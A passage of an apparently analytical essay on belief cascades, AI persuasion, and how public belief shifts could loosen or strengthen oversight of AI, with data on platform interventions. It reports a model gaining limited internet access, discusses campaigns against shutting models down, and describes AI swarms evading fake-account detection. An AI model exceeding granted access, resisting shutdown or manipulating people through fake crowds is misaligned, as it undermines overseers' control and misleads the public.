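Once the majority has switched, the new name should last without the minority, because anyone who goes back to the old name will fail to match the rest. But participants had no reason to care which name won. People may resist a false claim about their water more strongly than a new name for a face, because it matters to them whether the water is safe. The experiment is better evidence of what people will say to fit in than of what they believe. The result fits Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascades, in which people voice the dominant belief to avoid disapproval.

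A very small minority can protect a group when the truth is easy to see. In Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, people judged which of three lines matched another after hearing several planted participants give the same wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A campaign that relies on apparent unanimity therefore has to silence or hide nearly all dissent, because outnumbering it isn't enough.

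Beliefs can also persist because people and AI systems keep repeating them to each other, as in the lock-in model. Unlike in an information cascade, each repetition makes people more confident, so it takes stronger evidence to change their minds.

A belief that fades can still have permanent results if people act on it first. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people gave far more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with AI than after talking with professional fundraisers. The researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect, but the charity kept the first donations. Similarly, if AI conversations moved a fifth of voters by ten points on the eve of an evenly split referendum, the result would be about 53% to 47%. That result would stand even though most of the shift would be gone a month later.

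## Whether a belief shift would weaken oversight of AI

A false belief about AI harms oversight only when someone with the power to loosen it acts on that belief. Research on cascades usually measures how many people shared or believed a claim, but not whether it led to such action. At least four beliefs could lead someone to loosen oversight: that AI should replace the judgment of officials, that AI systems have a right not to be shut down, that the risks of AI are invented, and that trying to control AI is hopeless.

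Some of these beliefs could do damage without spreading widely. Passing a law takes a majority in parliament, but one minister and her budget director may be enough to approve a contract that hands an inspectorate's work to an AI system.

### Trusting AI over officials

If people came to think that AI judges better than officials do, agency heads would probably act first, by replacing caseworkers or inspectors with AI. A legislature might then end the right to have a human review a decision, and judges might begin to presume that the system was correct. Appeals would stop working, because nobody left would know enough about such cases to explain why a decision was wrong.

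Few people hold this belief so far. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 18% of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act for them without approval. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans would let AI do many medical and administrative tasks but largely wanted a human to check its work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims, the task closest to an official's job.

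AI could also look better by comparison if the public lost trust in officials. That trust is already low in the United States, where 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, according to a Pew survey described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. A campaign to discredit regulators might therefore strengthen this belief more than praise for AI would.

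For now, most people who distrust the government don't turn to AI companies instead. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

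People who use AI often are much more hopeful about it but only slightly less likely to want more regulation. In the same poll, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious, compared with 11% of people who used AI rarely or never. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. A single poll can't show whether using AI makes people hopeful or hopeful people use it more. Either way, wider use alone seems unlikely to turn the public against oversight.

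### A right not to be shut down

People who think an AI system can suffer might press its maker to keep it running even if it had serious flaws. A legislature might give such systems legal standing, and a judge could then make a regulator wait to withdraw one while someone argued its case. Such pressure and delays would weaken the power to withdraw a model, which other forms of oversight depend on as a last resort.

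*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about whether AI could have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from a point of view. The public's median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%.

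Both groups said they would need to be about two-thirds confident before giving an AI system any moral consideration. The typical member of the public was about 60 percentage points below that threshold, a gap six times the effect of a typical persuasive conversation with AI. But the forecasts for 2100 are close to the threshold, so opinion could reach it over decades without a cascade.

Moral consideration also doesn't have to include a right to keep running. A ban on cruelty to AI systems, for example, would still let a regulator switch them off. The closest thing to such a right in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues was "computing rights", which include maintenance and access to energy. When asked to imagine a system they were confident had experiences, 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers supported these rights.

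The same belief could also lead to tighter control. About 59% of the public thought AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous than those without, and 66% wanted governments to regulate them immediately. More of the public agreed (41%) than disagreed (31%) that developers should never build such systems. Most of the researchers disagreed (59%), and only 17% agreed.

Few Americans now worry about AI welfare. When Clearer Thinking asked people in the US about 16 concerns in October 2025, AI suffering worried them least. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites a survey in which about 20% of American adults thought sentient AI already existed. It also cites evidence that people who see an AI as conscious may be less willing to follow its advice. Someone might therefore fight to keep a model running even if they wouldn't obey it.

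Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that developers usually train their models to be cautious when discussing AI consciousness, and many of the models she tested denied being conscious. Many users receive these same denials, which currently discourage the belief that AI is conscious. If a large company trained its models to answer differently, the new answer would reach all their users at about the same time.

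The closest real case so far is the campaign to save GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. They protested on Reddit and X, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use it again.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Supporters signed petitions and protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on February 13. The first campaign had delayed the model's removal by about six months.

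The campaign shows that attachment can influence a company, but it doesn't show that users had established any right for the model. Many wanted a product back and made no claim that it was conscious. OpenAI could easily please them in 2025, and it could still refuse. A six-month delay would matter much more if a company were trying to withdraw a model because it was dangerous. Critics had already faulted GPT-4o for flattering its users, and that flattery may partly explain why some users defended it so strongly.

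The campaign also grew differently from an ordinary viral rumour. People formed their attachments over months of private conversations, and learned how many others shared them only when OpenAI took the model away. Counting posts before August 2025 would have given a researcher little warning.

### Invented risks and hopeless control

If lawmakers came to think that companies or activists had invented the risks of AI, they could cut a safety agency's budget or repeal the rules it enforces. Company directors who thought the same could shorten their company's testing. Few Americans would support such steps at present. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, 25% were not concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but only 7% thought it unimportant to set guardrails. At least seven in ten of the unconcerned did not call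 guardrails unimportant, so people can evidently doubt the worst risk and still want rules about the others.

Politicians can also resist oversight without thinking the risks are invented. President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the poll they describe, about 80% of Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Trump could disagree with most voters about these priorities and still keep his policy.

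Hopelessness would weaken oversight by leading people to give up. A voter might stop writing to her representative, and an engineer might approve a doubtful release because he expects a rival to release something similar anyway. The belief that oversight is hopeless also becomes truer as it spreads, since each inspector who gives up leaves the rest with less chance of success. Once enough people had stopped trying, evidence that control was failing would be accurate, so it could not be refuted as a false rumour about a laboratory can be. A cascade of hopelessness could therefore be much harder to reverse than the fragile cascades in the 1992 model.

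Many people already feel some of this powerlessness. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026, suggests that fear doesn't always lead to political pressure. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

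According to Jain, 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, about one in 18 ranked AI that highly. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. Some may have thought nothing could help, or been more worried about rent.

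People can think advanced AI is inevitable and still want limits on it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, found that Americans saw its development as inevitable, but nearly three-quarters wanted it slow and heavily regulated, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Fewer people may be willing to work for a pause than to support one in a poll.

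### When alarm spreads

Arguments about AI can also strengthen support for oversight. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superintelligent AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

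Participants estimated twice how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The 89 who answered both times chose from seven ranges. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people didn't change their answer. Another 29 chose a higher range the second time, and six chose a lower one.

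| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed about as much as people's do after a persuasive conversation with AI, and their confidence also rose the most. The figure for experts is based on two people who changed their minds. If this pattern holds more widely, a sudden wave of alarm or reassurance would mostly sway people who had given the subject little thought, a group that includes most voters.

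The audience was far from typical because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, assuming that companies would proceed unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, gave a median of 5%. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. There was no comparison group, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

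A much larger test of public reaction came six months later. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) put the post at 104 million views by the next day, though that number is hard to check.

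In the 1992 model's terms, two people with good private signals had spoken in turn and agreed, so anyone who followed them was relying on insiders' judgment.

Polls over the next month found widespread worry. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. But much of this worry predated the resignation. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

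| Opinion | Before the resignation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | 11% (August) | 21% (October) |

The first row is only a rough guide because it compares two pollsters who offered respondents different answer options. Each of the other rows compares a pollster's results with its own earlier ones. The resignation and the events around it seem to have changed how much AI mattered to people more than what they thought of it. Between December and August, the share who ranked AI among the top five issues grew by about half a point a month. At that pace it would have reached 12% in October, so the autumn added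 about nine points beyond the earlier trend.

Public attention can also fade. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs reports that the share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, though YouGov's polls showed concern rising again during 2025. Someone who wanted to weaken oversight might only need to wait for people to lose interest, or give them something else to argue about, rather than persuade them that AI was safe.

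Concern is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If attitudes to AI became a mark of party loyalty, people might start voicing them to win approval, as in Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascades. Oversight would then depend more on which party was in power. Support for regulation hasn't become a mark of party loyalty yet. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

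### What followed the alarm

Within days of the resignation, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

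Causes other than Coxon's resignation were already at work, so the order of events does not show that the resignation led to what followed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On September 20, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That incident gave OpenAI a reason to pause whether or not anyone had resigned. Companies may also back rules because they expect the rules to hold back competitors.

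In the November midterms, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. AI was a prominent issue, but it didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Navigator's figures fit this, since 61% of Americans ranked inflation among their top five issues, almost three times as many as ranked AI there. Chatbots probably had little direct influence on the result either. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of adults used them to get election information.

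Transformer nevertheless thought the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although any such bill would still need Trump's signature. In this way, a belief can gain influence from an election that was decided by something else.

Governments mostly responded with statements. After meeting President Xi of China in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

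Nobody can measure the effect of Coxon's post by rerunning the autumn without it, the way Music Lab ran the same market in eight worlds. The safest conclusion is that several events together made AI more prominent, which helped people who already wanted rules. The episode supports Jedlička's argument that societies react to AI, but three months after the resignation, most of the response was still proposals and promises, with little binding control.

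It also counts against a simple version of the first view, because a large shift in attention to AI favoured more oversight and started with people who had real evidence. This is only one case, so the next shift may go differently.

### When a short-lived belief does lasting damage

Delay protects institutions from a belief that fades. Suppose 45% of voters want to close an AI inspectorate, and a campaign suddenly raises that share. Assume that the increase then fades as fast as the effect of a conversation with AI. The part remaining after t months, for t of at least 1, is:

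0.4 × 0.89^(t − 1)

A campaign that adds 10 points creates a majority of 55%, but support falls to 49% after a month. If it adds 20 points, the majority lasts about five months, and if it adds 40, about 11 months. Each doubling of the initial effect adds only about six months. If a legislature had to vote twice, a year apart, almost any shift that faded this way would therefore lose its majority before the second vote. A snap referendum or an emergency decree would not provide this protection.

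The same delay can also prevent a good response. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes its seats in January, almost four months after Coxon resigned. If concern had faded at this rate from the start, less than a third of the increase would remain by then. But concern was still growing in October, probably because people kept hearing new warnings. The calculation applies to a belief shift caused by a single event, and a belief that people keep hearing about can easily outlast a parliamentary timetable.

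Courts and expert bodies can limit the effect of some sudden shifts in belief by demanding reasons for policy changes. In 1981, the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, the US Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had not properly justified the change. A government that wanted to drop safety tests for AI might face the same demand if a law required the tests. Courts can't do much to stop companies from dropping voluntary promises.

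Once a belief has produced a law, though, the obstacles that slowed the law's passage also slow its repeal. Suppose Congress barred American states from regulating AI and later voted to lift the ban. A president who still supported the ban could veto the repeal, and just over a third of either chamber could sustain the veto. A law passed by a majority that lasted one month could therefore stay in force for years, even if a much larger majority came to oppose it.

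An expiry date gives only limited protection against a law outlasting the belief that prompted it. Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Fear of terrorism had not disappeared by then, so this is only a partial example. But agencies had also built their work around the new powers, which made them harder to give up.

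Contracts and dependence can do similar damage without a vote. Suppose a minister, impressed by a wave of enthusiasm for AI, replaces 90% of an agency's inspectors with an AI system. Two years later the enthusiasm has gone and she wants them back. If each inspector can train one new colleague a year, the agency will need more than three years to return to its old size. If she had dismissed all of them, nobody would be left to train new ones. In the meantime, the AI system's own reports may be her main source of information about how well it works.

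A sudden shift in belief could lead to a gradual loss of control. Enthusiasm for AI would need to last only until a minister signed a contract to use it, because control would then erode as officials lost the skills to do the work themselves. A modest fashion among officials could cause the same loss just as well as a cascade through the whole country.

Publishing a powerful model is harder to undo than any of these decisions. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o against its users' wishes because the model ran on computers it controlled. But if a company briefly thought the risks were exaggerated and released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone could keep a copy. The company could stop distributing the model a month later, by choice or by court order, but it could not retrieve the copies.

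## Which limits on spread reduce the largest cascades

Correcting a false belief does little good once it has led a company to publish a dangerous model or a ministry to dismiss its inspectors. It would be safer to limit the belief's spread before then. Platforms and researchers have tried several ways to do this, but they usually measure the effect on average sharing, which poorly predicts the effect on the rare cascades that could do the most harm.

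### Lowering R and buying time

Suppose a false claim has a reproduction number, R, of 1.1 and takes two hours to pass from one person to the next. It has about an 18% chance of spreading until it runs short of new people. A platform could make people 10% less likely to pass the claim on, or make each step take ten times as long.

| Response | R | Chance of taking off | Time to reach a million people |
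|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 18% | A little over a week |
| 10% less sharing | 0.99 | 0% | Practically never |
| Steps ten times slower | 1.1 | 18% | About 12 weeks |

The small cut in sharing stops the claim because it brings R below 1. Slowing the steps only delays the spread, which is useful if people lose interest or someone publishes a correction in the meantime.

A small cut in R also matters for claims that could never spread across a country. Lowering R by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.81, roughly halves the average cascade, from ten people to about five. It reduces the chance of a cascade passing 1,000 people far more, from 1 in 100,000 to less than one in a trillion. The same 10% cut does much less against a very contagious claim, where lowering R from 2 to 1.8 reduces the chance of taking off only from 80% to 73%.

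### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp has tried the best-known limits. In January 2019, after a six-month test, it limited users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at once, according to WhatsApp's *more changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times. According to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020), the aim was to give accurate information a chance to catch up with misinformation.

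WhatsApp said that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards by 25%. About two weeks after introducing the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The second figure is the closest thing to field evidence about large cascades, because it covers only messages that had already been forwarded many times. But the company had no comparison group, and the pandemic was changing what people forwarded from week to week. Users could also get around the limit by copying the text into a new message.

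De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated WhatsApp's five-chat limit on forwarding in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, identified which groups shared members, and modelled how a message would spread among them. The five-chat limit slowed a message's spread by up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256, but a very contagious message still reached everyone in the simulation.

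Whether a limit stops a message or only delays it depends on how many people in each chat pass it on. Suppose each chat has 100 members, and one in 400 members forwards the message to as many chats as the app allows. Each chat then produces 0.25 new forwarders on average, so R, the average number of new chats reached from each chat, is 5 with a limit of 20 chats, 1.25 with a limit of five and 0.25 with a limit of one. The message spreads more slowly under the five-chat limit but dies out only under the one-chat limit. If one member in 50 forwarded it, R would be 2 even with the one-chat limit. Real limits lower R by less than in this example, because many people forward a message to fewer chats than the app allows.

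Delaying a message can still stop it if people soon lose interest. About 80% of the images that de Freitas Melo and colleagues tracked stopped circulating within two days, though some were still appearing two months later. A forwarding limit therefore protects better against a short-lived rumour than against a lasting suspicion, such as the belief that a regulator is corrupt.

In October 2025, WhatsApp was testing monthly limits on how many messages a person or business could send to strangers who didn't reply, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025). WhatsApp wanted to reduce spam, but such limits would also hinder AI-run accounts that message large numbers of strangers. The limits would affect ordinary users less, since those users mostly write to people they know.

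### Fewer steps between source and reader

Limits on relaying can also make the messages that people receive more accurate, without anyone judging what they contain. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, model a message about whether something is true. Each time someone relays it, misunderstanding, exaggeration or deceit may reverse its meaning. If that happens 10% of the time in either direction, the chance that the message still matches the truth after t relays is:

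(1 + 0.8^t) / 2

That gives 90% after one relay, 66% after five and 55% after ten, which is little better than a coin toss.

Hearing from many people can make up for this only if the listener knows how often messages change in each direction. Suppose "false" turns into "true" 12% of the time and "true" into "false" 8% of the time. After 20 relays, 60.5% of messages will call the claim true if it is true, and 59.3% if it is false. A listener who is even slightly unsure of these rates can't tell the two cases apart. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026), the same three economists prove that with such uncertainty, even perfectly rational people learn almost nothing from very long chains, however many independent sources they have.

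One way to reduce the largest cascades is to limit how many times people can relay a message. Many apps don't track this, but limiting how many people each user can send a message to can also help, because it cuts messages that have been relayed many times by a larger proportion than those from nearby. If everyone hears from ten others, each person receives 10 messages that have travelled one step, 100 that have travelled two and 1,000 that have travelled three, so 90% have travelled three steps. If everyone hears from three others, the numbers are 3, 9 and 27, so people receive fewer messages and the share that have travelled three steps falls to 69%.

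A limit on relays also cuts off the largest person-to-person cascades. With R at 1.1 and at most ten relays, the average cascade reaches about 19 people, and none can spread through the whole country. But the limit doesn't stop a celebrity's post from reaching millions in one step, and such broadcasts account for most of the largest cascades on Twitter. An AI swarm could similarly avoid the limit by posting the claim close to every reader in the network. The results for relay limits are also purely theoretical.

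### Removal, reduced visibility, prompts and bans

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) simulated several measures with a model fitted to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of false or misleading claims about the 2020 US election.

| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every post about a claim after 30 minutes | 94% |
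| Remove every post about a claim after four hours | 56% |
| Reduce a claim's "virality" by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Prompt people, so that they share 10% less | 26% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false claims | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |
| Stronger combination | 63% |

The modest combination reduced visibility for only 5% of claims and removed a fifth of those. It also showed prompts to all users and banned repeat offenders who were verified or had more than 100,000 followers. It reduced spread about as much as removing every post after four hours, while removing far less.

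Prompts that reduced sharing by 10% removed 26% of posts, because each post that people decided not to share would have led to others. The result for virality is harder to interpret because, in the model, the number of posts rises exponentially with a hidden virality score. If that score adds 5 to the exponent, cutting it by 10% removes about 39% of the posts in each five-minute interval, which makes it a much stronger measure than a 10% cut in sharing.

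The simulation shows how much these measures might shrink a large burst of posts, but not how often they would prevent an enormous one. In fewer than 1% of runs, posts multiplied without limit, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues capped growth at twice the number of posts observed in each interval. This was cautious, because runaway growth in the runs without any measures would have made the measures look more effective. But the cap also excludes the rare runaway cascades that would matter most.

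More recent work suggests that prompts achieve little. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated the Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. Prompts to think about accuracy reduced retweets by only 0.3 per user per month, and videos that teach people to recognise manipulation reduced them by 1.6. Both interventions applied only to untrustworthy sources, and neither noticeably changed how separate the audiences of different politicians and news outlets were. When all users had a chronological feed, those audiences overlapped more in every run.

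Greater overlap between communities may be good for debate, but it could let the largest cascades grow further, since a craze that can't spread from one community to another stays small. Pisani and colleagues did not simulate individual cascades, so their results can't show whether this happens.

Field experiments give better evidence about individuals but can't measure cascades either. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds and reported in 2023 that reshares amplified political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs. Everyone else on Facebook could still reshare, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if nobody could.

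Pisani and colleagues also describe a seven-week experiment on X. Moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, but moving others the opposite way had no comparable effect. One reason may be that people keep following accounts the algorithm showed them. Gentle reminders may not undo this, since *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that a field experiment on followers of misinformation accounts didn't change whom they followed. A platform that waits until a false claim is popular before it stops promoting the people behind it may therefore act too late.

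### Corrections that arrive in time

X displays a Community Note on a misleading post only if users who tend to disagree with one another rate the note helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied 6,757 posts on X that received notes between March and June 2023. They compared each one with posts that had grown in the same way until the note appeared but never received a note themselves.

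After a note appeared, reposts were 46% lower than in the comparison, but over the whole life of the post they were only 12% lower. This implies that about three-quarters of the reposts came before the note.

| Time until the note appeared | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 39% | 4% |
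| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Posts that received notes quickly may also differ from the rest in other ways, but the pattern fits how cascades grow. A note added on the second day would have missed most of the early audience for the fake video of James Talarico.

The percentage fall was similar for the most popular posts, so notes at their current speed do little to reduce the number of very large cascades. If every noted post lost 12% of its reposts, the number passing 100,000 would fall by only about 13% to 16%, assuming that large cascades become rarer with size as they did in the Facebook and Twitter data. But a note that halved sharing from the first minute would cut an R of 0.99 to about 0.5, at which cascades of more than 1,000 people practically never happen.

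Notes also shortened the longest chain of reposts from an average of 16.6 steps to 15.9, more than the drop in the number of reposts would explain. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that people who receive a post through a chain of strangers respond more to a note than the author's own followers do. Notes may therefore work better against person-to-person rumours than against broadcasts. Authors also seem to keep their audiences, so an account that has started one large cascade can start another. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that authors don't lose followers after receiving a note.

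Other estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both could be right if notes work on the posts that receive them but reach too few posts, too late, to change total engagement.

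AI could help produce notes faster. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that X lets contributors build bots that propose notes, and that since February 2026 X's own AI, Grok, has drafted notes that people then rate and improve. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers sped up notes and increased the number that people rated helpful. Forecasts made after half an hour could help reviewers decide which claims to check first, though they are only modestly accurate.

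Eight bots now write half of all Community Notes, according to a headline in the news outlet Indicator. If several of them rely on the same language model, they may all miss the same falsehood or repeat the same error. People still rate the notes to decide which ones X displays, and this protects against shared errors as long as they check the claims themselves. If they ask Grok whether Grok's note is right, their ratings are no longer independent of Grok.

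### Breaking up a shared AI signal

Forwarding limits and corrections can't do much about an error that millions of people get directly from an AI system and never share. Lu and colleagues simulated two remedies for this in groups of 60 people, each of whom was right 70% of the time without help. About 60% of them gave the AI little weight, and the rest trusted it too much.

One remedy was to give each person a separate AI verdict instead of the same one. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, this raised the share of groups reaching the right answer from 85% to 99%, and the share of the AI's mistakes that groups corrected from 19% to 99%. With a weaker AI, which was right 60% of the time, the share of groups reaching the right answer rose from 77% to 88%, and the share of mistakes corrected rose from 55% to 83%.

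The other remedy was to call in an expert, who was always right, whenever a group took a long time to agree, because people who keep contradicting an AI may have noticed a mistake. In groups that gave the AI little weight, this raised the share of mistakes corrected to about 70%. In the mixed groups with the stronger AI, only 31% of mistakes were corrected. People who trusted the AI too much made these groups agree quickly, so the expert was called in just 13% of cases.

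Separate verdicts directly reduce the risk of the largest cascades, since they make it much less likely that a whole country gets the same wrong answer. But Lu and colleagues assumed that the verdicts were independent, whereas real AI systems learn from much of the same text and share some mistakes. If every system got the same 5% of stories wrong, mixing them would not help with those stories. A platform would also have to accept that two neighbours might get different answers about where to vote.

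Mixing systems has one advantage over filtering out AI errors, the approach in Bos and Bosi's model, because nobody has to know in advance which answers are wrong. Lu and colleagues also suggest telling people where agreement comes from. A platform could say, for example, that 80 of the 100 people who called a story true had first seen the same AI verdict.

### Fake crowds and real people

Removing fake accounts could do more to prevent cascades than the drop in posts suggests. The woman described earlier has 20 friends and believes a claim only after three apparent sources post it. Two fake accounts posting the claim in her feed raise her chance of adopting it from about 0.1% to 18%, while one raises it to only 1.7%. Even if a platform catches each of the two fake accounts only 90% of the time, her chance falls to about 0.6%.

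The operator can respond by creating more accounts. If detection catches 90% of fake accounts, an operator who places 20 around each person will still have two left per person on average. Detection also harms real users. On a platform with 50 million accounts, of which 1% are fake, a system that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real people would flag about 450,000 fakes and 495,000 people. Catching an AI swarm's varied accounts might take a more sensitive test, which would also flag more real people who agree with one another.

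Proof of personhood would make extra accounts expensive by checking that each account belongs to a different person, ideally without revealing who. One company, World, does this by scanning irises. An operator could still rent accounts from real people. If each account cost $10, an operator could make up a quarter of a small group with eight accounts for $80, but making up a quarter of a platform with 50 million real users would cost about $170 million. Personhood checks would therefore be better at preventing a fake national majority than at protecting a small community, which a swarm could still take over and use as a base.

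These checks can't detect when a verified person lets an AI write her posts. They could also exclude people who have no accepted form of identification, or silence an engineer who would report a safety problem only anonymously.

Provenance labels record how an image or video was made and whether it has been changed since. Their effect on large cascades is unknown. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling political messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, but people may still be less willing to share something they know is fake. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes warning of altered media were among those associated with the largest falls in reposts. Labels may be most useful on genuine recordings, because anyone making a fake can leave a label off. They would help a news organisation prove that its video of an AI accident was real, but people could treat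 a missing label as a warning only if most genuine videos carried one.

### What limits would cost

A limit that applies to every message slows true warnings about AI as well as false ones. A platform that reduced the visibility of any post that spread very fast would have held back Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic before most people could judge it.

Delay may also hurt a true warning more than a false belief. Suppose an engineer warns that her company will publish a dangerous model on Friday. If a limit on forwarding makes her message take twelve weeks to spread instead of one, it arrives too late to act on. A rumour that regulators are corrupt can do just as much damage if it takes twelve weeks to spread.

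Limits on relaying also favour people who already have an audience. A minister or the head of an AI company can reach millions in one step, while an unknown engineer's warning or a small account's correction spreads only if other people pass it on. If people are more willing to pass on corrections than falsehoods, as the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues suggest, a limit on person-to-person sharing would sometimes suppress more true claims than false ones.

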